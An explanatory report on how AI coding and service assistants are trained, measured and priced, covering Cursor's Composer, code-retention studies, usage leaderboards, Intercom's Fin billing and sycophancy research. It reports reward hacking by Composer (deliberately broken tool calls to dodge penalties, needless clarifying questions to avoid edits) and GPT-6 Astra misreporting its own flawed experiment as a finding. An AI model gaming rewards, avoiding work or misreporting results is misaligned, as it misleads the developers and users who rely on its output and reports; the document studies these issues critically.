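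Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from its interactions with users, and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for loss of quality, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the Cursor engineering team's work, and Cursor says it covers correctness, code quality and efficiency. A version that pleases users but fails these tests should therefore not reach the public.

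In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the method increased the persistence of the model's edits by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels, the number of users or the margins of error. If the increase in persistence is relative and 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% would persist afterwards. Such gains could add up over many cycles, but Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced these.

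*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes similar measures that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. A "Keep Rate" tracks how much of the assistant's code remains after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to look for signs of satisfaction in users' replies. If a user pastes in an error report from a crashed program, the assistant has probably failed. Heule and Katz consider it a strong sign of success when a user moves on to the next feature, but this is less reliable than an error report, because people also move on when they have missed a mistake.

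ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports that Cursor may train on users' code, prompts and editing actions when its Privacy Mode is off. Companies with confidential code have good reason to keep Privacy Mode on, so this feedback may underrepresent them.

### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Composer learned to exploit a gap in how Cursor collected its training data. The model works by making tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so when Composer was likely to fail at a task, it learned to make an invalid call deliberately to avoid a penalty.

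Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call that Cursor discards effectively scores 0. Cursor fixed this problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If each now scores −1, the honest attempt becomes the better choice.

The second exploit was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of edits stabilised, though it does not give the new formula.

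Meta had decided against training its social chatbot directly on users' reactions partly because those reactions gave clarifying questions too little reward, whereas Cursor's formula gave them too much. Learning from behaviour can therefore push assistants in different directions, depending on the details of the reward, including how it treats doing nothing. Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing usefully teaches it not to interrupt. But a developer who gives Composer a task expects it to act, and a similar zero reward allowed Composer to avoid the work.

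### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from live use gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't happen. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In their view, each exploit becomes a kind of bug report that helps Cursor improve the training.

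The argument is persuasive for failures that users see quickly, such as crashes, because feedback on Composer's suggested edits typically arrives within an hour. Engineers can also compare the reward with other measures from live use, such as the share of responses that contain edits.

However, Cursor's two examples only partly support the argument. The model was not penalised for broken tool calls because Cursor had removed those cases from the data, so users' reactions to them could not correct it. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Users may well have been annoyed in both cases, but the model kept exploiting the reward until engineers changed the reward.

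The claim that a higher reward means a better model also depends on the reward being right, which reward hacking calls into question. Users want secure code, for example, but they may keep code with a security flaw they haven't noticed, and training then reinforces that code.

Jackson and colleagues expect future assistants to work for hours without supervision. They think users will then give feedback less often, but that the feedback should be clearer because it will be on a complete result rather than on single edits. This could help with errors that show up only when all the parts run together, but it would not help much with faults that take months to appear.

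### What retained code does not reveal

Suppose two versions of an assistant each make 100 edits. The first makes six obvious mistakes, which developers remove the same day, and two security flaws that nobody notices. The second makes three obvious mistakes, which are also removed, and six unnoticed security flaws. Developers therefore keep 94 edits from the first version and 97 from the second. The second has the higher retention rate, although it makes more errors in total and three times as many security flaws.

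Research on public code shows that unnoticed problems of this sort are common. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 changes that five AI assistants made or helped make in 6,299 projects. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each change, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of the project. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain without causing an immediate failure. In the latest version, 22.7% of the problems remained, and the figure was almost the same for those more than nine months old.

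The assistants also removed slightly more existing maintainability problems than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. One coding agent, Devin, referred to a variable that did not exist, which would crash the program whenever that part of it ran. The mistake took 42 days to fix, and until then a measure of retained code would have counted it as a success. Automated checkers raise false alarms (about 14% of a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand), and attackers can't exploit every risky pattern. Liu and colleagues also did not compare AI code with human code.

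Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared code written by AI agents with code written by people in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They found no clear difference in how quickly later changes replaced each group's lines. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Agents' code also produced 51% more high-severity security warnings per line.

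Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. A measure of retention would barely show this gap of 1.3 percentage points, because code also changes for many other reasons, such as adding a feature. Yet the additional bugs could do serious harm if they affected payments or patients' records.

The finding about bug fixes is disputed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated Xia and Miller's design on other data and also found no significant difference in overall survival. However, whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how the researchers classified the purpose of each change. In 88 analyses that varied the method, code from agents working under human supervision, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, while Devin's code showed no reliable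 difference. An earlier paper by the same team, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that bug fixes made up similar shares of the changes to agents' code (35.6%) and human code (32.5%). The dispute doesn't affect Xia and Miller's security result, which comes from scanning the code rather than classifying later changes.

Code can also become harder to maintain while a tool appears to be succeeding. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers' models suggest that these problems later slowed the projects down. Complexity still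 rose after accounting for the pace of development, so faster growth does not fully explain the increase.

None of these studies compares an assistant trained on users' behaviour with an otherwise identical one that was not. He and colleagues' data date from before Cursor described its retraining of Composer, and the other studies mix many models and products. The studies therefore can't establish that learning from retained code causes security flaws or complexity, but they do show that a company can't rule out these problems by measuring how much code developers keep.

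A project's reviewers could supply a better signal than the developer who requested the code, but only if they look for these faults. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied AI agents' proposed changes that people accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that a change's effect on security did not influence the decision. However, more than 98% of the changes had no net effect on the number of vulnerabilities, so the study had few cases in which reviewers could have reacted to such an effect. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code relative to human code. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so the lack of review may not explain the whole difference.

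Cursor now offers separate tools for some of the faults that users' immediate reactions miss. In September 2026, Lalkaka announced two of them in *Bots for the last mile*. One searches a project for security problems and fixes them. The other monitors each change after release and acts if something stops working.

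## Which measures do companies use, and what do their prices reward?

Cursor can see what happens to the code its model writes, but a company that buys an assistant may have much less information. It can track how much its staff use the assistant, count the customer questions the assistant closed, survey staff about it, or have experts grade its work. The contract also matters, because vendors have most reason to improve whatever earns them money.

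| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | How it can rise without better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | People who used the assistant in a given period | Whether it helped them | The employer makes use compulsory |
| Requests or tokens | The amount of use | Whether the use had a purpose | Staff repeat questions or leave agents running |
| Merged code changes | Changes that a project accepted | Their size and later faults | Developers split one change into several |
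| Resolution rate | Service conversations closed without a person's help | Customers who gave up | The company makes it harder to reach a person |
| Satisfaction score | Ratings from customers who respond | Everyone else, and errors nobody noticed | The company surveys only the easy cases |
| Trust survey | What people say about the assistant | Whether their trust is warranted | The assistant sounds more confident |
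| Expert grading | Work that meets a professional standard | Tasks outside the test | The vendor trains for the test |
| Penalised score | Right answers, minus a penalty for wrong ones | Questions with no agreed answer | The tester picks easier questions |

### What an employer's dashboard shows

GitHub gives employers that pay for Copilot three dashboards, none of which shows whether the resulting code is correct. The first shows daily and weekly active users, chat requests per active user and the acceptance rate for code suggestions. The second counts lines of code added and deleted with AI. The third groups developers by how far they have adopted Copilot and compares how many pull requests each group merges. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.)

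GitHub defines its counts carefully. It counts a request only when someone sends a prompt, so opening the chat window adds nothing. If Copilot automatically reviews a developer's pull request and the developer does not respond, GitHub records them as a passive user of the review tool, so automatic reviews don't inflate the number of active users. But clicking Copilot's Copy button counts as accepting its code, while copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not, so two developers who copy the same code can have different acceptance counts.

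Merged pull requests are the closest of these measures to finished work, because a project has to accept each one. GitHub divides the engaged users' monthly average by the passive users' average to get an "adoption multiplier", which it says shows "the relative impact of deeper Copilot adoption". But the two groups contain different people. Suppose engaged users merge 12 pull requests a month and passive users merge eight, giving a multiplier of 1.5. If the engaged users were already merging 12 a month before they had Copilot, Copilot has made no difference to their output. An employer could test its effect by giving it to randomly chosen teams first, or at least by comparing the same developers before and after they get it.

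### When employers reward use

People who know their use is being counted can raise it deliberately. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked colleagues by tokens used. It gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 employees. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing".

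Amazon had a similar leaderboard, Kirorank, which scored staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees set agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon had to pay for the computing power. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been a formal tool. Amazon had also said that tokenmaxxing would not affect performance reviews, but Fortune reports that several employees still worried that managers were watching their totals.

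In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The memo says that long-term outcomes are the best way to judge engineers, but that they can arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes relied on token use, adoption of AI tools and the number of code changes. The memo calls these measures "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex, but it also says that the measures correlate well with the outputs that matter.

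Both statements can be true. Teams that find AI useful will use more of it and may also deliver more, which would make the two numbers rise together. Ambitious teams might also do more of both for other reasons. The correlation is likely to weaken if engineers start using tokens just to be seen using them. Tilo reports that Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, so one measure of use is already a target. The memo sensibly suggests that managers look at the heaviest users and ask whether their teams deliver correspondingly more. It also tells engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work to document why, and to treat this as a useful finding, not a failure.

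Few employers have measured how much of their staff's AI use serves only to raise usage counts. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send at least 200 queries a month to an internal assistant. The rule persuaded many people to try the assistant for the first time, but query counts bunched at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

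The company later revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100. Its branches switched at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Under the old target, 69 of every 100 queries were useful. The change would have removed about 30 of those 100, only about three of them useful, leaving about 66 useful queries out of 70. A dashboard that counted queries would have shown a 30% drop in use, although employees were getting almost as much real work from the assistant.

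Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7%, which is harder to explain. If each salesperson made 60 fewer one-minute queries a month, the change freed only an hour of their time. The new incentives may have helped in other ways, and one company's result may not apply to others.

The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported that by July 2026 employers more widely had started to change how they encouraged AI use as its costs became clear. Cost gives employers a reason to discourage pointless queries, but it does not help them find inaccurate answers.

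### When a silent customer counts as satisfied

Companies that use assistants for customer service often track the resolution rate, the share of conversations that the assistant closes without a person's help. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges for its assistant Fin on this basis. According to Fin's pricing page, a monthly plan includes the first 50 "outcomes", and each one after that costs $0.99. Most outcomes are resolutions, which can be confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed when the customer writes something like "that helped". It is assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours without a reply counts as leaving.

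According to Fin's page, if a customer is frustrated by an answer and leaves, Fin counts an assumed resolution and Intercom charges for it. Intercom does not charge if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that businesses pay "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked. Fin's page contradicts this.

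Suppose two versions of a service assistant each handle 1,000 conversations. Version A answers nearly everything, while version B hands over more of the questions it is unsure about. Half of the customers who get a wrong answer ask for more help, and the other half give up.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations answered | 900 | 800 |
| Right answers | 720 | 740 |
| Wrong answers, customer asks for more help | 90 | 30 |
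| Wrong answers, customer leaves | 90 | 30 |
| Conversations counted as resolved | 810 | 770 |
| Charge at $0.99 each | $801.90 | $762.30 |

Version B solves 20 more problems and leaves 60 fewer customers with a wrong answer. Version A still has the higher resolution rate, 81% against 77%, and earns its vendor about $40 more. The result depends on how many customers get a wrong answer and leave without complaining. If everyone who got a wrong answer complained, version B would have the higher rate and earn more.

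The price can also reward guessing over asking a clarifying question. If Fin asks a question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom charges nothing, because Fin never gave an answer. If Fin guesses and the customer leaves, Intercom can charge $0.99. Training an assistant to maximise this income would teach it to guess more often, but the price list does not show that Intercom trains Fin this way.

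One company's complaints show how the rule can work in practice. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, February 2025) described staff correcting Fin's wrong answers before the customer could ask for a person. Fin counted these conversations as resolved, and Intercom billed for them. By May, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) reported that Intercom had changed the billing but that the resolution count was still misleading. Fin had marked 16 of the company's 40 recent conversations as resolved. Fin's pricing page still says that a company pays when a colleague joins after Fin has answered, unless the customer has asked for more help. One company's account cannot show how common the problem is.

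Satisfaction scores are at least based on customers' own opinions, but many customers don't reply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers rate a conversation and 85 of them are satisfied, for a score of 85%. If only 60% of the other 900 were satisfied, the true figure would be 62.5%. A company could also raise its score by asking for ratings only after conversations it had marked as resolved. And customers may give a high rating before they learn that an answer was wrong, for example if the assistant says a warranty covers a repair and they are billed for it a week later.

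Another option is to check the company's records. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tests agents on tasks in customer service, human resources and six other areas, then grades them on the final state of the databases. If the task was to issue a refund, for example, the grader could check whether the databases showed the refund. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 51% of the tasks, though newer models have come out since. This grading doesn't depend on whether the customer complains, but it could miss an agent that made the right entry in the database and told the customer something false.

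### Do people trust what they use?

Surveys suggest that people can use AI more while trusting it less, so an employer that treats rising use as a sign of trust could be wrong. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, and only 33% said they trusted it.

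Distrust does not always make people check AI output, either. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), and 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. People may skip the check because they are short of time, even if they consider the tool unreliable.

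Both surveys are more than a year old, and the tools have improved a lot since. Their questions were also broad, so a respondent who distrusts AI in general may have good reason to trust it for a specific task. If developers relied on their tools too much in 2024, the fall in trust by 2025 could have been an improvement. We can't tell from these surveys because, unlike the dermatology study, they didn't compare what people accepted with what was correct.

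### Having experts grade the work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and had people grade the results against the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although an employer comparing the two on Epoch's index of benchmark results would have seen almost no difference.

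The percentages are shares of the items on a marking list, not shares of tasks completed. In an earlier round of the same test, in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average of 65%, but noted that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. A few missing items can spoil a task. If a task has 20 items and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

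Hong and colleagues also found an error in a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager reading the report might have been impressed, but someone who checked the experiment's setup would have seen that the finding was false.

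Epoch's result may understate how useful the models are. Before the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, no model will ever appear to pass many. Research planning and graphic design also require more judgement than much office work, and a single organisation's standards may be unusual. In the November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using a model to grade the work.

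The Remote Labor Index uses an even stricter standard. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare each result with a paid professional's work. A project counts only if the AI's version is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. This score can't be compared directly with Epoch's 82%, because the index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough.

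### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Expert grading takes a lot of time, so companies also use tests with known answers. Most of these give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess, since a guess might earn a point and admitting doubt never can. They suggest stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and scoring answers as follows:

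- a right answer scores 1
- declining to answer scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t)

If the assistant has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher. An assistant therefore does best by answering when it is more than t sure and declining otherwise. When t is 0.75, each wrong answer costs three points. Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions:

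| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Plain accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20 |
| Assistant that sometimes declines | 72 | 3 | 25 | 72% | 63 |

The cautious assistant has lower plain accuracy but scores more than three times as much, because it gives eight fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones. If the two assistants differ only on the 25 questions that the cautious one declined, the other got 32% of those right. The cautious assistant therefore scores higher when t is above 0.32, and the other scores higher when t is below 0.32.

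The right threshold depends on how much a mistake would cost. For the wholesaler's analyst, a missed error costs 400 times as much as an hour's check, so t / (1 − t) should be 400, which makes t about 0.9975. For a first draft of an internal email, a threshold of 0.5 might be enough. A vendor could also choose a threshold that favours its own product, so a score means little unless the vendor states t and how many questions the assistant declined.

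The rule works only for questions with agreed answers, and it does not penalise declining, even though someone still has to do the work the assistant declined. An employer can account for that work by giving each declined question a small negative score, which lowers the confidence the assistant needs before it should answer.

### What seats, tokens and resolutions reward

Under a seat licence, an employer pays a fixed amount for each employee who can use the assistant. At £20 a month each, 1,000 seats bring in £20,000 a month whether staff ask one question each or a thousand. Each answer costs the vendor money to produce, so in the short term it makes more profit if people use the assistant less. But the employer must also decide whether to renew. If it looks at the number of active users when deciding, the vendor has a reason to encourage frequent visits, but if it grades a sample of the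 assistant's work, the vendor has a stronger reason to improve accuracy.

Under pay-per-use, the bill grows with the number of tokens or requests. An employer that ranks its staff by tokens then increases the vendor's income without getting anything in return. Mistakes can also increase it, if the user notices them and tries again. Suppose each attempt at a task costs £1 and the user keeps trying until one works. With a success rate of p, the average number of attempts is 1/p:

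- at 80%, each finished task costs £1.25
- at 50%, each finished task costs £2

The less reliable assistant earns its vendor 60% more for each finished task. A customer who compares the cost per finished task with a rival's would notice the difference and might switch, so competition limits this incentive. If nobody notices a mistake, nobody makes a second attempt, and the vendor earns £1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

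Pay-per-resolution removes the reward for long or repeated answers, because Fin charges at most once per conversation. It also gives the vendor a reason to solve problems customers would otherwise complain about. But the vendor still has an incentive to close a conversation with an answer the customer won't question. An employer could reduce that incentive by paying only for confirmed resolutions, or by having staff check a random sample of unconfirmed ones and deducting the failures from the bill. Many customers who get good answers never confirm them, though, so a vendor paid only for confirmed resolutions would probably charge more for each.

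### Advertising

Advertising revenue rises when more people use an assistant or use it more often. Someone who gets the right answer at once sees fewer advertisements than someone who has to ask three times. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, but not on its business plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, it said that advertisements would not influence answers, that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it put users' trust ahead of revenue.

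These are statements of policy, and evidence about OpenAI's behaviour is less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in late 2025 the company had a goal of increasing daily active users by 5%. That does not contradict the policy, because a company can try to attract more people without trying to keep each of them longer. But advertising makes each daily user more valuable. Employees on a business plan would not see the advertisements, but they could still be affected if OpenAI tuned a shared model on free users' behaviour.

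Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it said that Claude would stay free of advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its replies. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to increase how long and how often people use Claude, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Without advertisements, Anthropic has one less reason to pursue engagement, but it still sells subscriptions, which people keep only if they go on using Claude, and charges software developers by the token. Anthropic was also criticising a business model that its main competitor had just adopted.

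OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions with citations to medical literature. It is free to verified clinicians in the United States and earns money from advertising, much of it for drugs and medical devices. Because it is free, a doctor in a small practice can use it without waiting for an employer to buy it. Doctors are a valuable audience for advertisers, since a single prescription can be worth far more to a drug company than an ordinary purchase is to a shop.

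The company could favour advertisers' products in its answers, or an advertisement could influence a doctor even if the answer beside it was accurate. The business model alone is not evidence that either has happened. To test for the first, researchers could ask about conditions for which one suitable drug has an advertiser and another doesn't, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which drug has the advertiser. To test for the second, they could randomly show doctors the same answer with or without the advertisement and compare what the two groups prescribe for an imaginary patient.

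Advertising can also give a company a reason to keep its tool accurate. Doctors can open the papers the tool cites, and if it often misled them, it would lose the audience that advertisers pay for. This incentive depends on doctors discovering the errors.

### How much have companies disclosed?

Companies have said more about what they value than about how much weight they give each value. OpenAI has named the signals it uses as rewards in training, including correctness and users' ratings, but has not given their weights. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains in words how the model should balance honesty, helpfulness and users' long-term interests, but not how Anthropic scores a particular reply. Amazon's memo ranks long-term outcomes above usage, but Tilo points out that it doesn't say whether usage figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

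Some AI developers have published more detail. Han's team at Meta compared versions of a chatbot whose reward gave different weights to heart reactions, and reported what each version gained and lost. Cursor published a simplified version of the reward for its autocomplete model. Neither reward includes a weight for users' trust.

Fin's price list is unusually exact by comparison. Intercom charges $0.99 when a customer thanks Fin for an answer or doesn't reply within 24 hours, and nothing when Fin hands a frustrated customer to a person. Intercom may use quite different weights when it trains and tests Fin, but employers can see which conversations they will pay for and check some of those where the customer didn't reply.

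## Can an assistant be made more accurate without losing its users?

A company that wants its assistant to make fewer mistakes can retrain it, give it different rules, or change how people work with it. To judge a remedy, the company needs to know its effect on accuracy or sycophancy and its effect on user approval or use. Many researchers have measured only one of these, so a remedy that looks successful may have annoyed users or made the answers worse.

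### Does a friendlier model make more mistakes?

Training a model to be friendlier can make it less accurate, even though friendliness seems an obvious way to keep users while telling them things they don't want to hear. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

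| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so an average increase of 7.4 points is large. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

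Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates to 7.0 points. The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' errors, although the two styles may have differed in more than warmth.

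Accountants probably express sadness less often in their questions than people seeking personal advice do. But professionals often state their beliefs, as the wholesaler's analyst does when presenting a forecast of 12,000 cases. Telling the models how much was at stake barely changed the gap between the warm and original versions.

Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer, but the study did not measure whether people preferred them or used them more. Fernandes and colleagues found that people can be almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so a company that relied on ratings might not notice the extra errors.

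A single reply can be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the rewriting had preserved the content, and the extra errors appeared only when the trained models answered new questions. They suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from human writing that warmth goes with not contradicting anyone. They propose, but did not test, training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, or examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

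### Disagreement, doubt and extra steps

Three of the experiments described earlier measured both the quality of the work or answers and what users thought of the assistant. The table lists them with two remedies whose effect on approval is unknown.

| Remedy | Accuracy or quality | Approval or use |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the assistant to put accuracy ahead of agreement (Naveed and Fain) | 81.9% of answers right under pressure, against 59.6% by default | Lower satisfaction, respect and trust, but about as many messages |
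| Correct novices' mistakes instead of confirming them (Bo and colleagues) | Programs 49% of the way to a full repair, against 5% | No significant difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment |
| Make users state goals and plan before the assistant drafts (Kewenig and colleagues) | Briefs about 0.3 standard deviations better | Lower helpfulness ratings and more mental effort |
| Make the wording match the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Users judged the answers better but gave no more right answers themselves | Unknown |
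| Train the model in a cold style (Ibrahim and colleagues) | From 13 points fewer errors to 3 points more | Not measured |

Bo and colleagues' result is the most encouraging, because the students' work improved greatly and their ratings did not fall. But with only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in ratings. The students were also trying to fix a program, whereas the people who marked down Naveed and Fain's objective persona had been discussing their opinions. Disagreement may therefore reduce approval less when people have a practical problem to solve. Neither experiment tested tone separately from disagreement.

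Expressions of doubt are useful only if they are selective. Suppose ten of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If it expresses doubt about 12 answers and eight of those are wrong, a user can catch eight errors with 12 checks. If it adds a warning to all 100, the user would have to check every answer to catch all ten errors, and will probably learn to ignore the warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer unnecessary caveats and fewer overly declarative phrases, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI said the update made answers more accurate, but did not report how it affected users' ability to spot the remaining errors.

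Asking questions first can also help users or annoy them. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an assistant should often ask clarifying questions before giving advice, but should make a recommendation if the user wants one and has given enough context. This is draft wording for companies' rules, not a trial result. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, people had to answer questions before every draft in the first task, whether or not they needed to. An assistant that asked only when the answer could change its advice might keep much of the benefit and annoy users less.

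### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a rule against sycophancy. The facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and when users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as a "firm sounding board". In one example, a user calls an accurate definition "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects both a reply that only praises the definition and a vague reply that goes along with the complaint. It prefers a reply that calls the definition accurate and suggests what a longer version could add.

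OpenAI also rules out white lies and treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. An assistant would break this rule if it noticed the analyst's double count and only praised the layout, but not if it missed the error, so honesty rules can't replace the ability to find errors.

These rules are defaults that users, and businesses that build products on the model, can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that overriding a default such as truthfulness takes an explicit instruction, because OpenAI wants any change in the model's factual stance to be visible. But an employee may never see instructions that a software vendor has added, so an employer buying a tool built on an OpenAI model should ask the vendor what they are.

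OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, so the commitment is hard to check from outside. Despite this commitment, GPT-5.3 Instant used teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage people to keep chatting. OpenAI reduced the model's use of them in mid-March 2026, but did not report whether people then used ChatGPT less.

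Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar position. Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may be better off with less help.

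Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the goal behind a request. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an analyst who asks only for a chart should still hear about the double count. Anthropic warns just as firmly against needless caveats, lectures and too many clarifying questions on simple tasks, which could drive people away.

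Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI typically writes its rules up to three months ahead, so a rule may describe behaviour it hasn't yet trained into its models. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Do the models follow these rules?

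OpenAI's Model Spec Evals use 596 short prompts to test whether models comply with 225 parts of the Model Spec. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Guo and Wolfe report that GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82%, GPT-5.3 Instant on 84% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. GPT-5 Thinking's score may be inflated because it graded its own replies, although people had checked the marking guidance against example replies they had labelled themselves.

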